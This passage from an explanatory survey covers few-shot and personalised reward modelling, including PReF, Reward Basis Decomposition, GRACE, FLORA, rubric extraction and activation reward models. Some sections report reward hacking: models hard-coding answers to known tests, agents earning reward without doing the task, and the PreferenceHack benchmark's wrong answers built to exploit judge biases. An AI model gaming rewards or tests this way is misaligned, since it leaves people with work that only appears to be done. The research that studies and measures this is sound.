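*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, which finds its basis differently. It starts with a table in which each row is a person, each column is a pair of answers, and each entry is 1 or 0 depending on which answer the person preferred. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, finds a small number of patterns whose weighted sums approximately reproduce the table. PReF uses these patterns to initialise the feature network and the weights, then trains them by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a penalty on large weights. Without this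 initialisation, results varied much more between training runs.

The table is useful only if several people judge the same pairs. In PRISM they rarely do, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the participants and add 50 judgements for each prompt. Their other dataset was entirely artificial, with 84 simulated people who each had two traits, such as a preference for short answers.

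PReF also chooses which pairs to show a new person. It looks for the pair about which the current weights are least certain:

$$U(y_1, y_2) \propto \sqrt{\Delta\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \Delta\phi}, \qquad H = \beta I + \sum_s p_s(1 - p_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\,\Delta\phi_s^{\top}$$

Here Δφ is the difference in features between the two answers, p_s is the predicted probability for each earlier comparison s, I is the identity matrix, and β is now the strength of the penalty on the weights. Suppose β is 1 and the person has compared four pairs of answers that differed by 1 in length and had the same formality. If each prediction was close to 50 percent, each comparison adds 0.25 to the entry of H for length, so the four together raise it from 1 to 2. A new pair that differs by 1 in length alone then has an uncertainty of 1/√2, or about 0.71, while a pair that differs by 1 in formality alone has an uncertainty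 of 1. PReF therefore has a language model write two answers that differ in formality for the person to compare next.

With this method, 15 questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. On the dataset of 84 simulated people, PReF scored 77 percent after 5 answers from a new person, 83 percent after 10 and 85 percent after 20. An earlier method, which uses a network to turn a person's choices into a hidden description of that person, scored 78, 80 and 80 percent. The paper's text describes these scores as measuring how well the reward separates preferred from rejected responses, but the caption labels them win rates.

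Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the number of basis functions, using 40 comparisons from each new PRISM user. Adding more than six brought diminishing returns. The patterns in the original table also became much less important after about the sixth, so developers may be able to estimate a suitable number before training. Barreto and colleagues needed about 32 features to handle the greatest disagreement well, but their artificial people differed in 13 independent ways.

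In a test with 28 volunteers, PReF learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, using a basis from the simulated people. The volunteers then preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard answers 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77 percent). This is evidence that a simple basis can be useful for real people. But some of the advantage could come from tastes most volunteers shared, which a better average reward would also capture.

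*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for estimating each person's weights separately from other people's and as a single point estimate. PReF uses uncertainty to choose its questions, but scores answers using only its best estimate of the person's weights.

### Separating shared from individual preferences

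Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to measure how much individual weights contribute. It writes the weights of person u as

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is that person's deviation. Training penalises large values of each part separately. If setting every δ_u to 0 doesn't reduce accuracy on new comparisons, the individual part has contributed nothing useful. The weights can also be negative, which lets one person dislike what another likes.

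They tested the method on Community Alignment, another large collection of human comparisons, using 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. Its accuracy on new choices was about 3 percentage points higher than the pretrained reward model's 64 percent. The corrected version of LoRe scored 61 percent, about 3 points below the pretrained model, because it had nearly memorised its training data, on which it scored 99.5 percent.

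All of the 3-point gain came from the shared weights. Removing the individual deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty had suppressed the deviations, but removing the penalty made no difference. Looking only at people with at least 250 comparisons didn't help either.

They also fitted the basis and the shared weights on 140 people and adapted them to 60 new people. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6 percent of the new people's choices. After adaptation, accuracy was 65.4 percent with 5 comparisons, 65.5 percent with 10, 66.3 percent with 25 and 66.1 percent with 50. Adaptation therefore brought no benefit, though it may not have done any harm either, since the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On PRISM, where each person had far less data, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better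 than the weights of another person picked at random.

To check that the method could find individual preferences, the researchers invented 60 people with strongly opposed tastes. Each person's own weights predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's did. The researchers also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with opposite signs for two groups of people. Accuracy on new comparisons rose from 54 to 83 percent with 15 comparisons per person. This was enough data to find a strong preference of this kind, but the method could have missed weaker ones.

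The negative result may also be due to the method's features, which were frozen and came from a reward model that scores an answer the same way for everyone. Barreto and colleagues had found that ten comparisons were almost useless with features learned that way. The artificial preferences in both checks were directions in these frozen features, so the method was bound to have access to them, and the checks don't show whether the features retain what real people disagree about. Training the whole network on PRISM with rater numbers, as Barreto and colleagues did with artificial people, would be a fairer test of individual differences.

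Even so, the result changes what counts as evidence for personalisation. A better average reward for the same population can beat an off-the-shelf reward model without any personalisation, so the adapted reward must also beat that average on the new person's own choices.

### Preferences outside the shared features

A person's preferences lie outside the span of the features if no weighted sum of the features can reproduce them. More comparisons from that person don't help, because they change only the weights.

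Suppose the shared features measure length and formality, and Alice cares only about whether an answer is funny. If humour is unrelated to both features, the best weights are 0 and the model predicts her choices no better than chance. If funny answers also tend to be longer, the model learns to favour longer answers. If the differences in humour and length between the answers she compares are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the model predicts about 60 percent of her choices correctly, and training on more of her choices would not improve this. A language model trained on this reward would give her longer answers that may not be funnier.

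The main experiment by Barreto and colleagues doesn't test what happens when a new person cares about a property the shared features lack. The 500 new people had new combinations of likes and dislikes, but they judged answers by the same 13 properties as the training raters. Another experiment changed how likely new people were to like each property, but kept the same properties. Accuracy fell, though less than for the ordinary reward model. Leaving out one reward model at a time comes closer to testing a missing property, since the omitted model's preferences weren't guaranteed to be a combination of the others'. The positive results from that experiment suggest that shared features can be useful even when they don't fit a new person exactly.

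The clearest failure comes from LoRe's restriction on the weights. With a single basis reward, every person's weight has to be 1, so the model can't represent one person disliking what another likes. On the 60 invented people, LoRe scored 51 percent with one basis reward, while Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89 percent with one basis reward and weights of either sign. LoRe also reached 89 percent with two basis rewards, which could point in opposite directions. Accuracy may therefore be close to chance for people whom the model can't represent, even though the relevant feature exists.

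PReF chooses pairs of answers that differ in the features it already has, and its uncertainty covers only the weights on those features, so asking better questions doesn't reveal a missing feature. For example, its uncertainty about Alice's weights on length and formality could become very small even if it never asks her about humour.

A broader group of raters makes missing features less likely. If one person in a hundred cares about humour, a random group of 60 raters has a 55 percent chance of including none of them, and a group of 300 has a 5 percent chance. One such rater may still not be enough, because training with a limited number of features favours those that explain many people's choices. Barreto and colleagues suggest that developers could also add hand-written features for agreed measures such as safety and factual accuracy. Each adds only one weight to estimate for a new person.

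## Writing the reward as a program or a list of criteria

A reward built from a shared list of features can't express a preference for something the list leaves out. A reward written as a computer program has more freedom, because the program can define new conditions out of simpler ones. Alice's wish to keep the vase on the left but get rid of it on the right was beyond the additive features, yet it takes only a few lines of Python:

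```python
def reward(state):
    if state.vase_location == "right":
        return 0 if state.vase_intact else 1
    return 1 if state.vase_intact else 0
```

A program can also store what has happened so far, so it can reward a robot for continuing round a grid in the same direction. But a program can just as easily express the degenerate reward, by checking whether the current state is one of the observed ones. Several programs can fit the same few observations, so what the model learns depends on which of them it favours.

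### Learning a concept from four numbers

People have the same problem when they learn a concept from a few examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used a number game to study how they solve it. Eight people saw one or four random members of a hidden set of numbers between 1 and 100, then rated how likely other numbers were to belong to the set.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers like 8 and 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 1 if it was a power of two and near 0 otherwise. These examples also fit "even numbers" and "powers of two except 4 and 32", but people overwhelmingly generalised by "powers of two", which is narrower than the first rule and simpler than the second.

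Tenenbaum's explanation is Bayesian. Each candidate concept h has a prior probability, which the model multiplies by the likelihood of the examples X:

$$p(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1/|h|^n & \text{if } h \text{ contains all } n \text{ examples} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here |h| is the number of members, and the formula assumes that each example is drawn at random from them. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, and six powers of two if 1 doesn't count. The number 16 has a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers" and 1/6 under "powers of two", which is 8.3 times as high. After four examples, the ratio is 8.3⁴, or about 4,800. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Smaller concepts make the same examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

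The size principle favours a degenerate answer, the concept that contains only the examples seen. For 2, 8, 16 and 64, that concept makes the examples about five times as probable as "powers of two" does, so the prior has to outweigh this advantage. Tenenbaum's prior split the probability equally between familiar mathematical properties, such as squares and multiples of small numbers, and ranges of consecutive numbers, with very short and very long ranges less probable. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of the model, gives "just 16" a probability of less than 1 percent after the single example 16, compared with 33 percent for powers of four and 16 percent for powers of two.

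To predict whether a new number belongs, the model adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it. After the example 16, the number 4 fits powers of four, powers of two, squares, multiples of four and even numbers, and the online version gives it a 67 percent chance of belonging. Many concepts are still plausible after one example, so the predictions vary gradually from number to number. After four examples, one concept has nearly all the probability and the predictions become all-or-nothing. The model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 47 percent for an algorithm that always picks the smallest fitting concept. Tenenbaum found that algorithm too conservative after a single example.

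The size principle applies to a reward model when the observations are states that a person chose to bring about. It doesn't apply when a person labels states that a computer drew at random, as in the earlier calculation with conjunctions, because the chance of drawing a state then doesn't depend on what the person wants.

### When a short condition beats a list

A common prior over programs favours shorter ones, halving a program's probability with each additional bit of length. Suppose Alice's home again has ten yes/no attributes, and the robot sees several different states that she brought about. One program lists these states, using ten bits for each. Another requires "vase intact and door closed". Naming one attribute out of ten takes about 3.3 bits and giving its required value takes one more, so the two requirements take about 8.6 bits in total.

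We can also measure the likelihood in bits. The condition accepts 256 states, so each observation takes 8 bits to encode. With a list of n states, each observation takes only log₂ n bits. The table shows the total bits for the program and the observations, and the explanation with the lower total is more probable.

| Different states observed | List of the observed states | "Vase intact and door closed" |
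|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 34.8 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 104.0 | 72.6 |

With one or two observations, the list is more probable than the condition. With three, the condition is about four times as probable as the list, and with eight it is more than two billion times as probable. A preference for short programs therefore rules out lists within a few observations, but not after one observation of a state that is itself short to describe. A prior that favours natural programs can do better by giving even a short list a low probability, as Tenenbaum's prior does to "just 16". Language models are a convenient source of such a prior because they train on large amounts of code that people wrote for a purpose.

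### GRACE

Language models were writing reward programs before 2025, but they usually had information other than demonstrations to work from. According to *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), Eureka (2023) started from a task description and refined its programs using feedback on performance. *PROF* (2025) also gives the language model prior knowledge of the task and environment in its prompt. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, tried to infer the program from demonstrations instead.

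GRACE starts by showing a language model some expert trajectories and asking for several reward functions in Python. It then scores each function by how well it separates expert states from other states, such as those that a randomly acting agent reached:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\ln D_r(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left[\ln(1 - D_r(s))\right], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

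D_r(s) is the estimated probability that a state came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to the action. If π(a|s) is always 0.5, a reward function that gives every state 0 scores about −1.5, while one that gives expert states 2 and all others −2 scores about −0.3. This objective is the same as AIRL's, and a neural network trained on it learned the X-shaped reward on the plane. If GRACE generalises better, the reason must be the programs and how the language model writes them.

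Gradients can't improve a program's structure, so GRACE uses evolutionary search. It picks functions from the current population, favouring those with high scores, and gives each one back to the language model along with states it scored badly. The language model rewrites the function, and GRACE keeps the best of the old and new versions. The published settings were 100 generations with a population of 20.

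One reward function for a grid world first counted the agent as successful whenever it was within one square of its target. A later version required the target to be directly in front of the agent. In any other position, the agent got a reward of 1/(1 + d), where d is its distance to the target, so an agent four squares away got 0.2. Because the function finds the agent and the target anywhere on the grid, it can score rooms that were not in any demonstration.

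Finally, GRACE can train an agent on the best function for a limited time. If the agent finds a way to earn high reward without doing the task, its trajectories become new negative examples and the search continues. Sapora and colleagues repeated this step ten times in their tests on simulated robots, but left it out of their other experiments.

### GRACE on grids and simulated robots

BabyAI is a set of grid worlds with written instructions, such as "go to the red ball". GRACE used eight expert and eight random trajectories per task. Each episode ended on success, so the researchers counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, which gave eight positive examples per task. GRACE produced a useful reward from a single demonstration, and with eight, its rewards ranked all the expert states above the random agent's states in held-out trajectories.

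Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the rewards. The table shows how often these agents succeeded on some of the tasks. The researchers invented the new tasks.

| BabyAI task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door given its location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
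| Open a door | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Sort two balls by colour (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 individual tasks, and at least as well as the true reward on 16. The true reward was given only for success, so a reward that also increases as the agent gets closer can be easier to learn from. The comparison with GAIL isn't quite fair, because GAIL's network took images of the grid as input, while GRACE's programs read an exact list of what was in each square.

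The results on simulated robots are more modest. The table shows average returns over five runs, with standard deviations. GRACE used GPT-4o or the open model Qwen3-Coder to write its programs.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 ± 54 | 2,143 ± 80 | 2,106 ± 76 | 1,902 ± 183 | 2,056 ± 92 | 2,028 ± 82 |
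| Walker | 2,675 ± 292 | 2,072 ± 576 | 2,229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1,982 ± 101 | 2,108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6,239 ± 237 | 5,707 ± 210 | 6,085 ± 804 | 3,871 ± 408 | 5,521 ± 674 | 4,308 ± 306 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 ± 302 | 5,809 ± 106 | 5,921 ± 301 | 4,772 ± 251 | 6,521 ± 337 | 6,512 ± 291 |

GRACE clearly beat AIRL on Ant, but the neural methods GAIL and AIRL both beat GRACE on Humanoid when they had 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe Humanoid's states. They report how many demonstrations GAIL and AIRL used but not how many GRACE used, so the table doesn't show how much data the programs saved. GRACE made about 2,000 calls to the language model for each task.

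### Measuring a robot's progress from video

A robot in a real room has camera images instead of a list of objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLORA, which turns video into positions a program can use. A person or an object detector first marks the gripper and the relevant objects, once for each type of task. Tracking software then follows points on them in three dimensions, and FLORA expresses the points' positions in coordinates centred on the objects, discarding colour and texture.

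The language model GPT-4.1 writes a function that takes these positions and returns a progress score and the current stage of the task. The function contains adjustable numbers, such as how close the gripper must be to count as touching a handle. FLORA tunes these numbers on three of five demonstrations, using a search method called Bayesian optimisation. It scores the function by whether it identifies the stages correctly and whether progress rises over time. GPT-4.1 then receives the scores, including those on the other two demonstrations, and revises the function.

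The robot gets a reward of 1 for completing the task, plus γφ(s′) − φ(s) for each step from state s to s′, where φ is the progress score and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, moving from a progress of 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.14 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 0.24. Like the shaping term in EvIL, this addition leaves the best policy unchanged.

However, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the end loses nearly all the reward it earned. FLORA therefore adds a bonus for each milestone, which the robot keeps if it later has a setback.

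A separate signal still indicates whether the task is complete, and a trained classifier provided it in the real-world tests. The robot had to learn from the five demonstrations how to recognise progress, which is easier than learning what counts as success.

For the main transfer test, Xu and colleagues learned a reward from five demonstrations of a robot arm opening a box, then kept it fixed while they trained the robot for 30 minutes on each of five variations. ReWiND, the strongest alternative in their simulations, is a neural network that they trained on a large robot dataset as well as their own demonstrations.

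| Change | Completion signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shifted by up to 5 cm | 0/20 | 10/20 | 20/20 |
| Position shifted by up to 10 cm | 0/20 | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 0/20 | 2/20 | 15/20 |
| First new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| Second new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 17/20 |

This is strong evidence of transfer from few demonstrations, although it covers only one task and both new boxes had the same kind of hinge.

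It is less clear how much of the transfer comes from writing the reward as a program. Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a transformer network that received the same positions and trained on the same objective. They compared each reward's ranking of successful, partly successful and random attempts with the simulator's ranking. On the original simulated tasks, the correlation was 0.80 for the program and 0.60 for the network. The network tracked progress in successful attempts almost perfectly, but it was worse at recognising failures, which none of its demonstrations contained.

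When the objects started 40 centimetres away from their usual positions, the program scored 0.57 and the network 0.52, a much smaller difference. Removing the object-centred coordinates had a larger effect, lowering the program's score to 0.47. In that test, the input seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice between a program and a network.

The variety of the demonstrations also mattered a lot. On a lever-pulling task, the correlation for shifted objects was 0.92 when the five demonstrations covered the full range of positions, 0.71 when they covered half of it, and 0.17 when they covered an eighth. Five very similar demonstrations apparently provided too little evidence to rule out a program that worked only near them.

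### Criteria from 70 comparisons

For language models, a reward can be a rubric, a list of written criteria that another language model uses to judge answers. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extracted such criteria from 70 preference pairs without training any model.

For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that could explain why people preferred one answer. A judge then applies these criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the other answer, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times. This produces a pool of criteria that each explain at least one choice, but many overlap.

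To remove the duplicates, the method converts each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects a set R that maximises

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^{\top}E\right)$$

The columns of E are the lists of numbers, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε was 0.5. If each list is a vector of length 1, C is 0.80 for one criterion. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The method added pairs in batches of ten and stopped when new batches no longer increased C, at 70 pairs and about 60 criteria.

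The table shows results on RewardBench2, a set of test questions for reward models. All the judges are based on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model.

| Judge | Preference pairs used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 0 | 74.4% |
| Five example pairs in the prompt | 5 | 72.6% |
| Standard hand-written instructions | 0 | 78.9% |
| Learned criteria | 70 | 80.9% |
| Skywork reward model | 26 million | 78.2% |

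General instructions written without using any of the pairs account for about 4.6 of the 6.5 points that the criteria gained, so the table supports a narrower conclusion than Xie and colleagues' claim that human preferences are highly compressible. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, improved only from 86.7 to 86.9 percent. The language models could apparently already recognise most of what makes an answer good, and the criteria prompted them to check for it. Extensive training could still do better, as a Skywork model based on Llama scored 86.5 percent.

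Pairs labelled by GPT-4 worked almost as well as pairs labelled by people. The method therefore seems to find standards that most raters share, and this test doesn't show whether 70 comparisons could reveal one person's unusual sense of humour. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) instead looks for individual standards, inferring a user's preferences from text they have written. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also does this, using past interactions to write a description of the user for the judge's prompt.

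Criteria can also serve as features. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a language model compares two answers on each criterion separately, and a function combines these judgements to decide which answer is better overall. This resembles the reward models with shared features, except that a person can read what each feature means.

But plausible criteria don't always help. *C2* (2026) found that a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself, and addressed this by training on both helpful and misleading rubrics. Criteria can also become outdated as the model trained on them changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds new criteria during training, much as GRACE adds its agent's mistakes, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone.

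### Programs that fit for the wrong reason

A reward written as code can still memorise its examples. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how models that learn to write code by passing tests can hard-code the answers to the known tests and fail on everything else. A reward program could likewise hard-code eight observed end states and fail on any others.

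A more likely failure is a condition that separates the positive and negative examples but doesn't capture the goal of the task. On the task of sorting two balls by colour, GRACE sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. A random agent seldom picks up and drops both balls, so its trajectories would rarely expose the mistake. Sapora and colleagues note that one suitable negative example would fix it.

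The reward that GRACE found for Hopper does little more than describe the data. It adds and subtracts amounts according to whether certain numbers in the robot's state are positive or negative, because, according to its comments, expert states typically have these signs. Nothing in the code refers to hopping. One comment describes a bonus for when the first number is negative, but if that number is −1, the line subtracts 2 from the reward. A person can find this error by reading the code, which would be impossible with a neural network's parameters, but the search kept the function because it scored well.

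BabyAI dates from 2018 and its code is public, so the language model may also have trained on it and recalled the reward instead of inferring it. Sapora and colleagues invented their three new tasks to check for this. On two of them, even the true reward produced almost no successful agents, so little can be learned from the results. On the third, agents trained with GRACE's reward succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents trained with the true reward. GRACE can evidently learn something about an unfamiliar task, but its near-perfect scores on the public tasks may overstate how well it infers rewards from eight demonstrations.

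Some goals are also hard to express in code or words. Sapora and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go to the cat. A person recognises a cat at once, but nobody can write a short program that finds one in an image. A written criterion can use the word "cat" or "creative", but the score then depends on how the judge interprets that word. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) lists novelty, creativity and depth of reasoning among the qualities that still need better assessment.

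Sapora and colleagues suggest combining the two forms, so that a program handles the logic and calls a trained network to find the cat. The program could then stay short, but we would again have to ask how the network generalises to cats it has never seen.

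## Adapting a pretrained language model from a few examples

Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Qualities that people care about, such as politeness and accuracy, affect which words come next, so the model learns to represent many of them. A few examples then only have to show that a person wants politeness, rather than brevity or good cheer, because the model has already learned what politeness is.

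Suppose the model represents 1,000 concepts that could explain a choice between two answers, and one of them matches everything the person chooses. If each of the others matches the person's choice in a random comparison half the time, then after ten comparisons only about one wrong concept still fits, on average. After 15, the chance that any wrong concept still fits is about 3 percent.

Real concepts overlap, which makes it harder to select the right one from a few comparisons. If the politer answer is also the longer one in 90 percent of comparisons, and a person always picks the politer answer, there is a 35 percent chance that length fits ten of their choices equally well. If the person wants something the model doesn't represent, more comparisons can only select the closest concept it does represent.

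The simplest way to adapt a pretrained model is to put the examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Developers can also change the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another while it processes a text. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that the examples change its parameters. Fine-tuning can produce the widest range of changes in the model's behaviour, so it carries the greatest risk that the model will memorise the examples.

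### Selecting a concept through activations

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that does not change the model's parameters. It turns each labelled example into a question, such as whether a response meets a criterion or which of two responses meets it better. As the model processes the question, the method records the output of every attention head at the last word. An attention head is a component that collects information from earlier words, and a large model has hundreds of them.

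The method then averages each head's outputs over the examples, which keeps what the examples share and partly cancels their differences. If the outputs vary between examples with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.29 with 12 examples and about 0.09 with 130.

Only some heads are useful for the criterion, so an algorithm searches for a good set. It draws a random set, inserts the averages at those heads, and checks the model's answers against labelled examples. Heads in successful sets become more likely to appear in the next draw. The search runs for 600 steps. A model with 800 heads has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible sets, so the search could overfit too, but it has much less freedom than fine-tuning because the inserted values are averages over the examples.

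To score a new response, the method prompts the model to answer whether the response meets the criterion, inserts the averages at the chosen heads, and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward.

The researchers tested this on LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in four categories for testing reward models.

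| Method | Labelled examples per category | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which response is better | 0 | 57.9% | 72.0% |
| The same, with examples in the prompt | 8 | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Probability of "Yes", nothing inserted | 0 | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| Activation reward model | Up to 130 | 68.8% | 77.2% |

The prompting method had far fewer examples than the activation method, but that doesn't explain the whole difference on Qwen. The activation method reached 76.1 percent on Qwen with only 12 examples, and about one point more with 130. Fine-tuning Qwen on 130 examples with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, gave 73.6 percent.

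Reward models trained on much more data score higher than the activation method. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists average scores of 89.0 and 90.4 percent for two open 8-billion-parameter reward models with large labelled training sets. The activation method averaged 77.2 percent on Qwen, though the base models differ.

The researchers suggest that a few examples work best for narrow criteria such as safety, because a few examples can't cover a subject as varied as mathematics. The results only partly support this. Safety improved a lot on a separate benchmark with images, but on the text benchmark Qwen gained about 2 points on safety and 8 on reasoning.

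Some additional results also look unreliable. The researchers report that results generally improved when they averaged more examples per entry, but LLaVA's accuracy fell from 68.8 percent with two examples to 65.0 percent with eight. One row of the Qwen results matches a LLaVA row in every column, which looks like a copying error.

### A test of resistance to reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model instead of doing what people want. To test for this, the researchers built a benchmark called PreferenceHack. Each text comparison pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that a language model rewrote to be longer, to use a format such as a numbered list, or to sound more positive. For each of these biases, the activation method got 80 examples and was tested on another 920.

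| Judge | Wrong answer longer | Wrong answer formatted | Wrong answer more positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (a 2024 model), no examples | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen, no examples | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen, 8 examples in the prompt | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen, activation method | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
| LLaVA, activation method | 49.2% | 79.9% | 90.1% |

The change on length shows that a few examples can greatly change a model's choices when it already represents the relevant difference. Without examples, Qwen chose the wrong answer 98.6 percent of the time, so reversing its choices would have given 98.6 percent accuracy. Qwen could already recognise length, so the examples only had to reverse its preference.

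But each set of 80 examples had the same bias as its test. A reward model could do well on the length test by learning to prefer shorter answers, and then penalise a correct answer that needs to be long. Training on the length examples and testing on the formatting ones would show whether the model had learned to prefer accuracy instead. The benchmark also uses fixed answers, whereas a language model in training can generate new answers that exploit other flaws in the reward.

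### When choices in the prompt aren't enough

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a limit of in-context learning mathematically. In their model, each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A simplified transformer sees M comparisons from a new person and predicts the next choice:

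$$P(\text{second option preferred}) = \sigma\left(\hat{\mu}^{\top} U\,\Delta\phi\right), \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\,\Delta\phi_j$$

Here Δφ is the difference in features between the two new options, and Δφ_j is the difference in comparison j. The label z_j is 1 if the person chose the second option and −1 otherwise, and σ is the logistic function. The average μ̂ contains all the transformer's information about the person. The transformer multiplies this average by a matrix U, which it learned from other people's data and which stays fixed for the new person.

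Sun and colleagues proved that, for some populations and features, the predicted probabilities stay wrong for some people even with unlimited training data and unlimited comparisons in the prompt. This happens because the average doesn't grow in proportion to the person's weights.

For example, suppose the only feature is politeness, and one answer is always 1 unit more polite than the other. Someone with a weight of 1 chooses the polite answer 73 percent of the time, so their average is 0.46. Someone with a weight of 6 chooses it 99.8 percent of the time, so their average is 0.995. The second person's weight is six times as large as the first's, but their average is only about twice as large. If U is 2.16, the prediction is right for the first person but too low for the second, at 90 percent instead of 99.8 percent.

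In this example, the transformer still picks the right answer for both people. With more features, it can also get the features' relative importance wrong. Suppose two independent features each differ by 1 or −1 between the answers. For someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the entries of the average have a ratio of about 3.2 to 1, close to the true ratio of 3 to 1. For someone with weights of 6 and 2, the ratio is about 56 to 1, so the second feature appears almost irrelevant, and no fixed matrix can correct this distortion for everyone.

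In Sun and colleagues' proof, the failure to recover a person's weights from binary choices comes from the fixed linear step. The proof therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that binary choices are fundamentally insufficient, even for expressive transformers. In the politeness example, each average corresponds to exactly one weight, so a non-linear function could recover the weight from it. Logistic regression, the method for fitting personal weights on shared features, also recovers the weights from enough varied comparisons.

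Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. They assume that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option, so a strong preference usually leads to a quick decision. Under this model,

$$\Delta r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

where Δr is the difference in reward and t is the response time. For the person with a weight of 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, which gives 1. For the person with a weight of 6, the values are 0.995 and 0.083, which gives 6. Replacing each choice with this kind of ratio makes the summary proportional to the weights, so one fixed matrix works for everybody. However, the proof averages over many people who share the same preferences and answer the same questions, and a new user is only one person.

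Sun and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on simulated choices. Without response times, its accuracy was 92.5 percent for the kinds of people in the training data and 69.4 percent for a new kind. With response times, the figures were 90.5 and 87.5 percent. On real choices between risky food options, with 16 examples from people outside the training data, accuracy was 63.1 percent without response times and 70.5 percent with them. With four examples, response times raised accuracy only from 58.1 to 60.5 percent.

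GPT-2 has many non-linear layers, so the theorem doesn't explain its failure. It may have learned a shortcut that worked only for the people in its training data. If so, training on more varied people might also help. Large language models are even further from the theorem's assumptions, since they have to find the features in text themselves. They can still adapt poorly from a prompt, as two models from 2024 did in tests by Barreto and colleagues.

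Response times may also be less useful for text. Someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, so a slow choice doesn't necessarily indicate a weak preference.

### Getting more from each comparison

Some researchers keep the usual comparisons but generate extra training data from them. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) started with 1,000 labelled pairs of answers. A frozen language model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers from its last layer. A variational autoencoder then compressed each embedding to 16 numbers, added a little noise, and decoded the result into a new embedding. The new embeddings kept the labels of the originals, and a small network learned the reward from the original and new embeddings together.

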